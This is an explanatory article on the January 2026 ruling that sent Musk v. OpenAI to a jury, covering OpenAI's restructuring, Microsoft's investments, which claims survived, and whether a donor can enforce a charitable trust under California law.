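# The January 2026 ruling that sent Musk v. OpenAI to a jury trial

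## The dispute and how it reached the court's decision

On 15 January 2026 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a US district judge in Oakland, California, refused to end Elon Musk's lawsuit against the artificial intelligence company OpenAI before trial. Musk's claims against OpenAI and two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went to a jury, as did one claim against Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime investor. On 18 May 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, the jurors found that Musk had filed his suit too late, and the judge agreed, so the jurors never decided whether the claims were true.

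Musk alleged that he had funded a charity on the understanding that it would stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and that Altman and Brockman had then turned it into a business to enrich themselves. They denied it. By this time Musk had his own competing AI company, xAI, and the defendants called him "a frustrated commercial competitor", according to New India Abroad's *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial*.

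Gonzalez Rogers gave her reasons in a written ruling, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), hereafter the January order. She calls Altman, Brockman and the various OpenAI entities the "OpenAI defendants", which distinguishes them from Microsoft. She also recounts the company's history at some length, relying on documents whose existence neither side disputed, though the two sides disagreed about their meaning.

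### A nonprofit to rival Google

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015. After months of discussion, they had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task. They feared what AGI might do without restraint and agreed that a foundation should own it. OpenAI (2015) argued in its launch announcement that researchers with no duty to produce a financial return could concentrate on benefiting the public. Altman and Musk became co-chairs, and they and other backers pledged $1 billion, although OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

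The founders put some of this into the company's incorporation papers, which Gonzalez Rogers quoted in an earlier ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Under those papers, OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and would seek to open source its technology (release it for anyone to use) "when applicable", which left it considerable discretion over when to do so.

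Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to the January order. Musk has also used that figure, describing it as about 60 percent of OpenAI's early funding. Roughly $25 million came in quarterly payments of $5 million during 2016 and 2017, and the other $12.7 million paid for OpenAI's office space from September 2016 to September 2020. Other sources give higher totals. Gonzalez Rogers wrote "$44+ million" in March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Musk's lawyer had put the total at about $45 million, and The Republic reported $40 million plus four Tesla cars.

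Musk donated to OpenAI through intermediaries. At first he gave through YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, which accepted donations on OpenAI's behalf until OpenAI had its own tax-exempt status. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gives up ownership of the money and takes the tax deduction immediately, then recommends which charities should receive it. OpenAI's lawyers later argued that Musk had lost any right to sue by giving this way.

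### From charity to public benefit corporation

By 2017 the founders believed that AGI would take far more capital than donors would supply. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever appeared to favour adding a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". The fraud claims later centred on the assurances Altman and Brockman gave Musk that autumn about staying a nonprofit, and on the private notes Brockman kept at the time. Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 but agreed to keep donating and advising. He paid just under $10 million more towards the office space, and made his last payment on 14 September 2020.

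On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that no existing legal form suited it, so it had devised a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, and anything above the cap would belong to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. For the first round of investors the cap was 100 times the sum invested. OpenAI testified in the case that the cap across the whole partnership was "north of $250 billion". OpenAI also moved all its employees, and nearly all the intellectual property it had developed by then, from the nonprofit to the new company.

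Microsoft then became the main source of outside money in the record before the court. Gonzalez Rogers gives the terms of its three large investments in the January order:

| Date | Amount | Company that received it | Most that Microsoft could take out |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | OpenAI LP | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | OpenAI LP | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | OpenAI Global, LLC, which replaced OpenAI LP as the vehicle for investors | $60 billion at first, rising 20 percent a year from January 2025 |

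A further $750 million followed in late 2024. In addition to a share of profits, Microsoft acquired rights to sell products based on OpenAI's work and became the exclusive supplier of cloud computing to both the nonprofit and the subsidiary. It also built the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models. The 2019 agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive commercial licence to one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not open source it.

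The most recent change came on 28 October 2025, more than a year into the lawsuit. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced that the for-profit had become a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Such a company can make money for shareholders but must also pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of others it affects. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. At closing it held 26 percent of the shares, against roughly 27 percent for Microsoft and 47 percent for employees, former employees and other investors. All of them now hold ordinary stock that rises in value with the company, without the 2019 cap on returns.

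OpenAI reached this arrangement after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and it says the nonprofit has controlled the business throughout. Musk answered that formal control meant little once the staff, the technology and most of the financial upside had left the nonprofit. The two descriptions could both be true, which is part of why the case was hard to resolve on documents alone.

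### The lawsuit up to the end of 2025

Musk sued first in a California state court and then, on 5 August 2024, in federal court. The federal filing date was the relevant one when the parties later argued about deadlines. In November 2024 he expanded the suit to 26 claims, some of them under antitrust law, and added Microsoft as a defendant and xAI as a plaintiff. He also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that keeps things as they are until trial. Part of the requested order would have barred OpenAI from taking any step towards converting to a for-profit.

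That part rested on charity law. A charitable trust is property given for a specific charitable purpose, which the recipient must by law use for that purpose. Musk maintained that he was a settlor, a person whose gift creates such a trust. The defendants said that Musk, who had given his money away and left the organisation years before, lacked standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim to court).

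Gonzalez Rogers, whom President Barack Obama appointed in 2011 and who had handled Epic Games' dispute with Apple, was sceptical at the hearing in February 2025. O'Brien and Ortutay reported in *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion* (2025) that she described the case as "billionaires vs. billionaires" and asked why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, replied that the relationship had been "built on trust". The judge said that was a lot of money to hand over "on a handshake". A week later, Musk and a group of investors offered about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. The judge thought the bid undercut his argument that a change of ownership would do irreparable harm.

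She refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. To get one, Musk had to show, among other things, that he was likely to win at trial. On the charitable trust claim, he had a set of emails but no document setting terms for his gifts, and she called his chances "a toss-up". But she also thought the public had a real stake in whether a charity could lawfully become a business in this way, and she offered an early trial on that question, as soon as autumn 2025.

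On 4 April 2025 the judge scheduled the trial for 16 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Altman Fight Over OpenAI Overhaul Set for March Trial* (2025). That day she also put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely, as Atkins reported in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* (2025). This split the lawsuit into phase one, about OpenAI's founding promises, and phase two, about the antitrust and remaining claims. The January order concerns only phase one.

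Musk filed a second amended complaint on 22 May 2025, and OpenAI brought counterclaims. The judge told Musk to choose between two overlapping theories, and on 9 October he dropped a claim that he and OpenAI had an unwritten contract. He kept one for unjust enrichment, a demand that a defendant give back a benefit it would be unfair to keep. The OpenAI defendants then moved for summary judgment, asking the judge to throw out all four claims that remained against them in phase one. Microsoft filed a separate motion on the three claims against it.

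### The hearing and the order

Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on both motions on 7 January 2026. She told the lawyers, "This case is going to trial," and said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure. Some coverage treated her remarks as the decision. The Reuters report in New India Abroad opened by saying that Musk had persuaded the judge that day to allow a jury trial, although it mentioned further down that a written order was still to come. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) noted that she had not issued a formal ruling.

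The difference matters for more than the date, because the judge had not settled everything at the hearing. Swift reported in *Musk claims against OpenAI over for-profit conversion going to trial* (2026) that Microsoft fared much better than OpenAI in her spoken remarks. She told the lawyers that she had yet to decide whether to dismiss the unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft. Eight days later she dismissed that claim but kept Microsoft in the case on another. She also indicated at the hearing that she would probably have the jury decide first when the alleged fraud took place, and consider the fraud itself only if Musk had sued in time. By 16 March she had changed her mind, writing in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) that she would not divide the trial and that the jury would address the deadline for each claim.

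The judge set the trial date before issuing the January order. The trial was scheduled for 30 March when the lawyers argued the motions. By 13 January, two days before the order, the judge had moved the start to 27 April and reserved 19 trial days running to 22 May, according to MLex's *US trial between Musk, OpenAI set to begin April 27 in Oakland* (2026). By then, anyone who had been in the courtroom must have known there would be a trial. The written order gave the reasons and the exact list of claims to be tried.

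### How summary judgment works

Summary judgment is a ruling that ends a claim without trial. Under Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court grants it when there is no "genuine dispute" over a "material fact" and the law favours the party asking. A fact is material if it could change the outcome. A dispute about a material fact is genuine if a reasonable juror could decide it either way, and lawyers call such a dispute a triable issue.

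The party that wants the ruling has to present its argument first. Musk would have to prove his claims at trial, so the defendants did not need to disprove them in advance. Under a 2010 appeals court decision about the software company Oracle, they only had to point to a necessary part of a claim and argue that Musk had no evidence for it. Musk then had to produce evidence, such as sworn testimony, emails or other records, because the accusations in a complaint do not count.

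The judge then reviews both sides' evidence. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* (1986), she must view it in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion and draw every justified inference for that party. This is because deciding which of two witnesses to believe is the jury's job, and a judge who chose between them on paper would be taking it over. Gonzalez Rogers made much the same point at the January hearing, where she said that the case was partly about "whether a jury believes the people who will testify". The judge therefore assumes that the jurors will believe the opposing party's evidence and asks whether that party could win even then. If it could not, a trial would be pointless.

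A denial therefore means only that the claim could succeed. When Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the charitable trust claim in March 2025, Musk was making the request and had to show that he would probably win, so a toss-up meant that he lost. In January 2026 the defendants were making the request, and a toss-up was enough for Musk to defeat it. She could therefore rule against him and then for him without changing her view of the evidence. Toberoff went further, telling Bloomberg Law that the ruling confirmed there was "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances to Musk (*OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers had written that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive.

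In the January order, the judge herself decided whether the law allows a donor to enforce a charitable trust, because that is a legal question. On the facts, she held only that there were disputes for a jury to resolve, including when Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue. Musk said 2023, and she ruled that a reasonable juror could accept that date. In May, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had waited too long, according to Michigan Public (2026).

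## Which claims survived and which fell

Gonzalez Rogers ruled on seven claims in January 2026 and let five go to trial. All four claims against the OpenAI defendants survived. Microsoft defeated two of the three against it, leaving only the claim that it had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties to Musk. FindLaw's text of the January order numbers the claims as "counts", the legal term for separate claims in a complaint. The seven claims made up six counts because Musk brought Count IV against both OpenAI and Microsoft.

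| Count | Claim | Defendant | Result in January | Main reason | Before the jurors in May? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XVIII | Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI defendants | Survived | Musk had standing, and a juror could find that he gave the money on set terms | Yes |
| VI | Constructive fraud | OpenAI defendants | Survived | It rested on the charitable trust claim, which survived | No, Musk withdrew it |
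| VII | Fraud | OpenAI defendants | Survived | A juror could find that Musk relied on false assurances and sued in time | No, Musk withdrew it |
| IV | Unjust enrichment | OpenAI defendants | Survived | A juror could find that Musk sued in time | Yes |
| XIX | Aiding and abetting breach of fiduciary duty | Microsoft | Survived | A juror could find that Microsoft knew of the alleged breach | Yes |
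| V | Tortious interference with contract | Microsoft | Fell | Musk had given up the contract on which it depended | No |
| IV | Unjust enrichment | Microsoft | Fell | Musk had no evidence that Microsoft received a benefit directly from him | No |

Musk dropped the two fraud claims just before the trial to "streamline the case", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) then described the trial as being about two claims, leaving out the one against Microsoft. Piedmont Exedra (2026), a California news site, counted three. It called the Microsoft claim "aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust", whereas the January order uses "breach of fiduciary duty". Both labels refer to the same claim, since the duty came from the alleged trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the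 jurors did not reach the claim against Microsoft because they found that Musk had brought both claims against OpenAI too late.

### From 26 counts to seven claims

Musk's *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) lists 26 counts on its cover pages, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the same number in its March 2025 order. The number then fell in stages, though it rose temporarily when Musk rewrote three claims that the judge had dismissed.

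| Date | What changed | Counts still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | Musk filed the first amended complaint | 26 |
| 4 March 2025 | The judge dismissed two counts | 24 |
| 1 May 2025 | She dismissed five for good, and three more with permission to rewrite them | 16 |
| 22 May 2025 | Musk filed new versions of the three | 19 |
| 12 August 2025 | She dismissed the three permanently | 16 |
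| 9 October 2025 | Musk gave up the implied contract claim | 15 |

Nine of the last 15 belonged to phase two. The other six were the counts in the January order.

The two claims the judge rejected in March 2025 had little to do with Musk's donations. One relied on a federal law that bars anyone from serving as a director of two competing companies. Musk pointed to Reid Hoffman, who had sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft, and to Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee who had attended OpenAI's board as a non-voting observer. Both had left OpenAI's board before Musk added the claim, and the judge saw no evidence that either would return. The other claim accused OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing. Musk brought it on OpenAI's behalf together with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who worked for him. California law allows only a few groups to bring such suits, including a nonprofit's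 current members, and neither Musk nor Zilis was still a member.

In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers estimated that the full case would not be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. She offered an early trial on the charitable trust claim, and perhaps the related contract claims, but only if the other claims waited. The two sides then disagreed about which claims should go first, and she adopted OpenAI's list. It was not yet clear that Microsoft would be part of the first trial. Atkins reported that when Gonzalez Rogers split the case on 4 April, Microsoft asked to take part even if she dismissed the claims against it, and that she called the request "not logical".

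Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, ruled on the phase one claims on 1 May. She considered only whether Musk's accusations, if true, would support a valid claim. The claim for an express contract, meaning one stated in words, failed this test. Both sides agreed that no single document contained such a contract, and she rejected Musk's argument that emails from 2015 to 2019 amounted to one. But she let him argue that the parties' conduct had created an unwritten agreement.

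Four other counts ended permanently that day. Two further claims that Musk and Zilis had brought on OpenAI's behalf failed for the same reason as the self-dealing count. A California false advertising claim failed because Musk had helped write the public statements that he said had misled him. The fourth count accused Microsoft of aiding the alleged fraud. By Musk's own account, the false promises were made between 2015 and early 2019, and Microsoft did nothing to help OpenAI become a business until July 2019. The judge held that later conduct could not make Microsoft liable for an earlier false promise. The timing was less of a problem for the claim that Microsoft aided a breach of duty, because the alleged wrong in that claim was the conversion of the charity, which was still going on while Microsoft was investing.

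The judge let Musk rewrite three counts. One alleged that OpenAI had breached the duty of good faith that the law reads into every contract, but it repeated his implied contract claim. The other two were filed under the federal racketeering statute (RICO), which requires a pattern of specified crimes. She wrote that developing technology and setting up subsidiaries were not such crimes. Musk rewrote all three counts, and she dismissed them in August. MLex (2025) quoted her as finding that the new complaint still failed to provide "the level of detail" that the racketeering claims needed, and that the good-faith claim was still a duplicate. The August dismissal was final, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025).

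Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), the version in force in January, lists 21 counts, but not all of them were still active. The judge had already dismissed the express contract claim, as Musk acknowledged in a footnote, but it stayed in the complaint because other claims relied on the same paragraphs and removing them would have meant extensive rewriting. The complaint also still lists the claim about shared directors. Without those two and the three claims the judge dismissed in August, 16 remain. The claims were also renumbered in this version, so the charitable trust claim, for example, moved from Count XX to Count XVIII.

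The other total comes from OpenAI's motion for summary judgment (OpenAI, 2025), which described a "kitchen-sink lawsuit" and listed 13 dismissed claims. Ten had been dismissed entirely and three only in part. The interference claim and the claim of aiding a breach of duty to Musk were dismissed against OpenAI's for-profit companies but continued against Microsoft. Musk's complaint treated those companies as extensions of OpenAI, and under California law an agent cannot interfere with its own principal's contract. The federal false advertising claim was dismissed for Musk personally but continued for xAI.

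### The choice between a contract and unjust enrichment

Musk had to choose between his claims for breach of an implied contract and for unjust enrichment, which started from opposite premises. An implied-in-fact contract is a real agreement that a court infers from how people behaved. Musk's unjust enrichment claim was based on quasi-contract, an obligation that a court imposes whether or not anyone agreed to it.

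Gonzalez Rogers had given Musk a confusing instruction in May. She wrote that he could bring "either a quasi-contract or unjust enrichment claim, but not both", although elsewhere in the same order she treated these as two names for Count IV. A later order required him to make a further choice. OpenAI said in its motion, quoting that later order, that Musk gave up his "allegations that a contract existed between the parties" when he kept unjust enrichment in his notice of 9 October.

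OpenAI filed that motion eight days after Musk's notice, and its lawyers emphasized that he had "jettisoned his lead contract claim entirely". Dropping the claim was awkward for Musk, who had accused OpenAI of breaking its founding agreement, but it also took an argument away from OpenAI. Its lawyers believed that California law barred the fraud claim under a rule that limits when someone can sue over a broken contract as if it were a separate wrong. Since Musk no longer alleged a contract, they left the argument out and reserved the right to bring it back if he relied on one again.

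The judge granted Microsoft judgment on Musk's claim of tortious interference with contract, which means deliberately causing someone to break a contract with another person. Musk had to prove that he had a valid contract with OpenAI, that Microsoft knew about it and set out to disrupt it, and that the resulting breach harmed him. In May 2025 the judge had let the claim proceed because Musk had adequately alleged an implied contract, but by January 2026 he no longer alleged one. Microsoft pointed this out in a footnote and Musk's side conceded it at the hearing, so she did not consider whether Microsoft had interfered.

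Microsoft also won on Musk's unjust enrichment claim, which he had not dropped. His donations had gone to OpenAI, and he had no evidence that Microsoft had obtained any benefit directly from him or had a quasi-contractual relationship with him. He also conceded at the hearing that this claim relied on the same evidence as the aiding and abetting claim and sought the same relief.

Losing the standalone unjust enrichment claim did Musk little harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) notes that he could still seek unjust enrichment as a remedy for aiding and abetting. He could ask the court to make Microsoft give up its gains, but he would first have to prove that Microsoft had knowingly helped with a breach.

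### What waited for phase two

A footnote in the January order lists the nine counts that the judge had set aside for phase two:

- Four federal antitrust counts. Two, under the Sherman Act, concern agreements that restrain trade and attempts to monopolise a market (Counts VIII and IX). Two, under the Clayton Act, concern exclusive-dealing terms and acquisitions that reduce competition (Counts XII and XIV).
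- Two counts under the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust law (Counts X and XIII), and one under a California law against selling below cost to injure competitors (Count XI).
- One count under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices generally (Count XVI).
- The federal false advertising count that xAI still had (Count XVII).

Most of these are complaints a competitor would make, and xAI was better placed than Musk to make them. In the first Sherman Act claim, the plaintiffs accused OpenAI and Microsoft of telling investors not to fund OpenAI's rivals. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in March 2025 that Musk himself lacked standing to bring this claim, because any harm to competition would have fallen on his company. When xAI sought an injunction on the same basis, it relied mainly on three news articles and admitted that it could not produce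 a sworn statement from any investor. Altman denied the accusation under oath, saying that OpenAI had only warned certain investors that they would lose access to its confidential information if they took more than a passive stake in a competitor.

The judge gave the articles little weight. She also noted that xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's investors, which made it hard to argue that the alleged boycott was causing irreparable harm. But she was deciding only whether to grant an injunction, not who would eventually win, and the claim stayed in the case.

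Phase two also included OpenAI's counterclaims, which accused Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign" through press statements, social media posts and lawsuits, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court* (2025). OpenAI also called his 2025 bid for its assets a sham. Swift (2025), in *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*, reported that one counterclaim alleged unfair competition and the other tortious interference. Musk asked the judge to dismiss the counterclaims, and she refused in the August 2025 order that ended his racketeering claims. OpenAI's interference claim concerned "prospective economic advantage", meaning business it expected to do in future, so unlike Musk's claim against Microsoft, it did not depend on an existing contract.

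## Whether a donor could sue at all

Whether a donor could sue was the legal question in the January order that mattered most to people with no stake in OpenAI. In the United States, the state attorney general normally makes sure that a charity keeps to its purposes. CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a chapter of an online trusts casebook, gives the general rule that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust unless its terms allow it. Its example is a suit against Yale University by alumni donors, students and a benefactor's heir, which a trial court dismissed for lack of standing. Luís Calderón Gómez, a tax specialist at Cardozo Law School, told Fortune (2024) that US law "is not very favorable to donors in that regard".

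If Musk could sue, so could other people who had given a California charity money for a particular purpose. Whether he could sue also affected his constructive fraud claim and his remaining claim against Microsoft, since both depended on the alleged trust.

OpenAI argued that a settlor has no right to enforce a charitable trust after giving the money away. It also argued that Musk was not the settlor, because other organisations had owned the money before it reached OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers had already rejected the first argument in a footnote to her March 2025 ruling, where she found Musk's standing "sufficient as a settlor" for the motion then before her. Lovely's *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision* reported that she had found his standing uncertain, but the judge's doubt was about whether a trust existed. OpenAI tried again after the two sides had exchanged evidence, and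 she rejected the argument again, this time explaining her reasons at length.

### *Holt* and the special interest test

She began with the Supreme Court of California's *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964). The college trained osteopaths, doctors who put special emphasis on the muscles and skeleton. In 1961 most of its trustees began turning it into a conventional medical school called California College of Medicine. Three of the 26 trustees sued to stop them. The attorney general said that only he could bring such a case, and that he had reviewed the plan and found no harm to the public interest.

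Justice Roger Traynor, writing for the majority, let the three trustees sue. The beneficiaries of a private trust can go to court themselves, he explained, but a charity's beneficiaries are usually too indefinite a group to do so, so the law gives the job to the attorney general. But an attorney general may never hear of misconduct, and has too many other duties to pursue any but serious cases. A trustee "or other person having a sufficient special interest" could therefore sue as well. Traynor added that the attorney general had applied the wrong test, because a charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, even if a new use would also serve the public.

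The plaintiffs in *Holt* were trustees, and Traynor mentioned donors only in passing. He wrote that donors who direct their gifts to certain purposes have an interest separate from the general public's. Gonzalez Rogers relied on that remark but acknowledged that it was dicta, meaning the court did not need it to decide the case.

Another passage in the opinion is less helpful to Musk. Quoting an older case, Traynor wrote that only someone with a "definite interest in the property" could object to its use. That meant a trustee, a beneficiary or someone with a reversionary interest, which is a right to get the property back. Musk had told the court that he claimed no such right, so he could sue only if later law had widened the rule.

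### A professorship at UCLA

Gonzalez Rogers cited *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), in which the California Court of Appeal held that a donor could sue. In July 2000, L.B. Research gave $1 million to endow a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery at UCLA's medical school. The agreement called for a full, tenured professor who was a trained cardiac surgeon and an established researcher. If UCLA broke the terms, the money would go to the University of California's San Francisco campus.

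A university lawyer told the Los Angeles Business Journal that a colleague had worried about how specific the requirements were, but that the university believed it had a suitable candidate. In October 2003 L.B. Research sued, complaining that UCLA had chosen an unqualified person and refused to give the money to San Francisco. UCLA replied that only the attorney general could bring such a case. The trial court agreed, but the appeal court reversed the decision.

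Gonzalez Rogers described this as a case about a donor enforcing a trust. But the appeal court had held, on the limited record before it, that the gift was not a trust. It read the agreement as a contract under which UCLA would forfeit the money if it broke the conditions, and held that L.B. Research could sue on that contract. The court added that L.B. Research could have sued even if the gift had created a trust, because the attorney general's power does not "in this type of case" deprive the donor of standing. Musk needed this second ground, but it takes up little of the opinion and consists mostly of quotations from *Holt*.

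OpenAI argued that "this type of case" meant one in which the donor had kept a reversionary interest. Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the money would have gone to another campus, not back to L.B. Research.

OpenAI had also cited *Patton v. Sherwood*, a 2007 California appeal decision, for the "well established" rule that a settlor without a reversionary interest cannot sue. It had cited two more decisions, from 2016 and April 2025, in which federal trial courts in California refused to read *L.B. Research* as changing that rule. Gonzalez Rogers discussed none of the three. She wrote that OpenAI had cited "no new case law" to suggest that her earlier ruling was wrong, although the April 2025 decision came a month after that ruling.

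### Which Restatement California follows

The judge's main answer to the older cases was that the law had moved on. The Restatements of Trusts are summaries of trust law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes and revises from time to time. Courts often follow them but do not have to. The Second and Third Restatements give different lists of who may sue to enforce a charitable trust:

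| Who wants to sue | Second Restatement, section 391 (1959) | Third Restatement, section 94 (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general or other public officer | Yes | Yes |
| Co-trustee | Yes | Yes, and a successor trustee too |
| Person with a special interest | Yes | Yes |
| Settlor | No | Yes |

The comments to section 94 acknowledge that it departs from the traditional rule. They give two reasons: people who give to charity reasonably expect their terms to be respected, and charitable trusts need better enforcement. They also state that a settlor has a special interest in the trust's purposes, so under the newer text someone in Musk's position qualifies both as a settlor and as a person with a special interest.

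OpenAI replied that no California court had adopted this change. It argued that a federal judge applying state law must follow the state's highest court and may not predict its future rulings. *Holt* was also a problem for Musk, because Traynor had cited section 391 with approval. If Traynor brought the Second Restatement into California law, he arguably brought in its exclusion of settlors as well.

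Gonzalez Rogers read *Holt* as adopting a general approach of following the common law of trusts as the Restatements describe it. California's Probate Code also adopts that common law, which the state's courts treat as still developing. She cited four California decisions between 2011 and 2022 that had consulted the Third Restatement. In the most recent, a dispute within Narcotics Anonymous, the court wrote that the Third Restatement had "updated the relevant provision" on who may sue. She noted that OpenAI had found no case requiring California to adopt the new Restatement provision by provision, let alone phrase by phrase.

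The Narcotics Anonymous decision is the closest of the four, but OpenAI pointed out that it concerned people who might benefit from a trust, not settlors. In a 2016 decision, the court said only that courts "may look to" the Third Restatement for guidance. None of the four relied on section 94 to let a settlor sue. Since California courts have so often followed the newer Restatement, Gonzalez Rogers reasonably predicted that they would follow this part too, but only a California court could confirm that.

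She also held that Musk had standing through a special interest, even apart from his status as settlor. This adds less than it might seem to, partly because some of her reasoning came from the same comments to section 94. She relied on Musk's right to give advice, but the documents she cited included his agreements with the donor-advised funds, which allowed him to advise the funds. She also cited some evidence that he had attached conditions to his gifts, an issue in the separate dispute over whether a trust existed.

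### A Delaware charity in a California court

OpenAI argued that section 5142 of California's Corporations Code did not apply to it because it is a Delaware corporation, though its headquarters are in California. The section lists who may sue over a breach of a charitable trust by a nonprofit corporation: the corporation itself, a member acting in its name, a director or officer, the attorney general, anyone the attorney general authorises, and a person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. Musk had asked California's attorney general for authorisation but had not received it.

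OpenAI argued that the statute covers only charities organised under California law, apart from exceptions that did not apply, and that no court had ever extended it to a charity from another state. It also invoked the internal affairs doctrine, under which only one state, usually the state of incorporation, should regulate how a corporation runs itself. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed in a footnote, writing that the doctrine does not apply where another state has a more significant relationship with the parties and the transaction. OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, did most of its work there and had allegedly breached its duties there.

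That answers the argument about the doctrine, but she did not address the statute's definition of a corporation. Musk also does not clearly fit any category on the list. She found that he had standing under the statute because of his special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest". Neither is on the list, and Musk had given up his contract claim three months earlier. If she was right about the common law, he may not have needed the statute.

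### Money that passed through other hands

OpenAI's other objection was that Musk's donations had gone through intermediaries. He gave first through YC.org, OpenAI's fiscal sponsor, and later through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, which owned the money and let him advise on where it went.

According to the January order, OpenAI told Musk to give to YC.org, which assured him before he donated that it could pass grants on to OpenAI. His agreements with all three organisations stated that his contributions were "unconditional and irrevocable" and that he no longer controlled them. Neither side could identify a time when YC.org or a fund had failed to pass the money on as he asked.

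OpenAI argued that Musk had never made a cash donation to it, and that if the gifts had created a trust, the settlors were Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org. It said his other contributions did not help his case either, because the four Teslas had gone to the four employees he chose, and his time and expertise were not property that anyone could hold in trust.

Article III of the Constitution requires anyone suing in federal court to show a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and that a court could remedy. OpenAI argued that Musk had no legal interest left in the money he had donated and so could not have suffered such an injury. It relied mainly on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), a decision by the Ninth Circuit appeals court that Gonzalez Rogers had to follow as far as it applied.

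Philip Pinkert opened a donor-advised fund (DAF) with Schwab Charitable in 2007. He later sued over fees he considered excessive, saying they left him less money to direct to charities. The Ninth Circuit held that he had no right to direct the money and could only recommend how to use it. Schwab had followed his past recommendations, and he had accepted the fees when he donated. Woehrle (2022), in *The Door to the Courthouse Finally Closed Shut for DAF Donors?*, asked whether such donors could still sue.

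The statement in *Pinkert* that helped OpenAI most was that the donor lacked standing because he "gave up title to and control of his donation". The January order attributes it to the Ninth Circuit, but it comes from the decision under appeal, *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2021), by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning was narrower. It found that Schwab had not interfered with the donor's right to advise, so it did not decide what kind of right that was.

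Gonzalez Rogers gave three reasons why *Pinkert* did not defeat Musk:

- Pinkert sued the fund over a side issue, its fees. Musk was suing the charity that ended up with the money, for breaking the alleged terms of the gift.
- Musk relied on a right that he had kept and used, the right to advise the funds to donate to OpenAI.
- Beeler had distinguished Pinkert's case from *L.B. Research*, where the donor made a restricted gift and sued to enforce the restriction.

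The difference between suing a fund and suing a charity is the most persuasive of these. A dispute over fees that a donor has agreed to pay has little bearing on a charity that breaks its word. OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion, that Musk's case was weaker than Pinkert's because he was one step further from the money. The right to advise does not distinguish the two cases well. Pinkert had the same right and lost partly because nobody had infringed it, and nobody had infringed Musk's either, since the funds did what he asked. The comparison with *L.B. Research* assumes that Musk's gifts carried restrictions, which was disputed, and L.B. Research had given its money directly to UCLA's foundation under a signed agreement.

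### How an unconditional gift could carry conditions

Musk's donations to the funds had to be unconditional. A donor can take the tax deduction only if the charity that runs the fund has "exclusive legal control" over the money, and Schwab's rules, for example, prohibited conditional contributions. Yet Musk said the same money reached OpenAI with his conditions attached.

Gonzalez Rogers dealt with this briefly. She wrote that Musk had advised the donations and the funds had carried them out, and that denying him standing would leave "a large swath of charitable trusts" with much less enforcement. She also noted OpenAI's concession at the hearing that his gifts to the funds were unconditional and irrevocable, though that seems to help OpenAI more than Musk. She gave reasons why a court might want to hear his claim but did not explain where the conditions came from.

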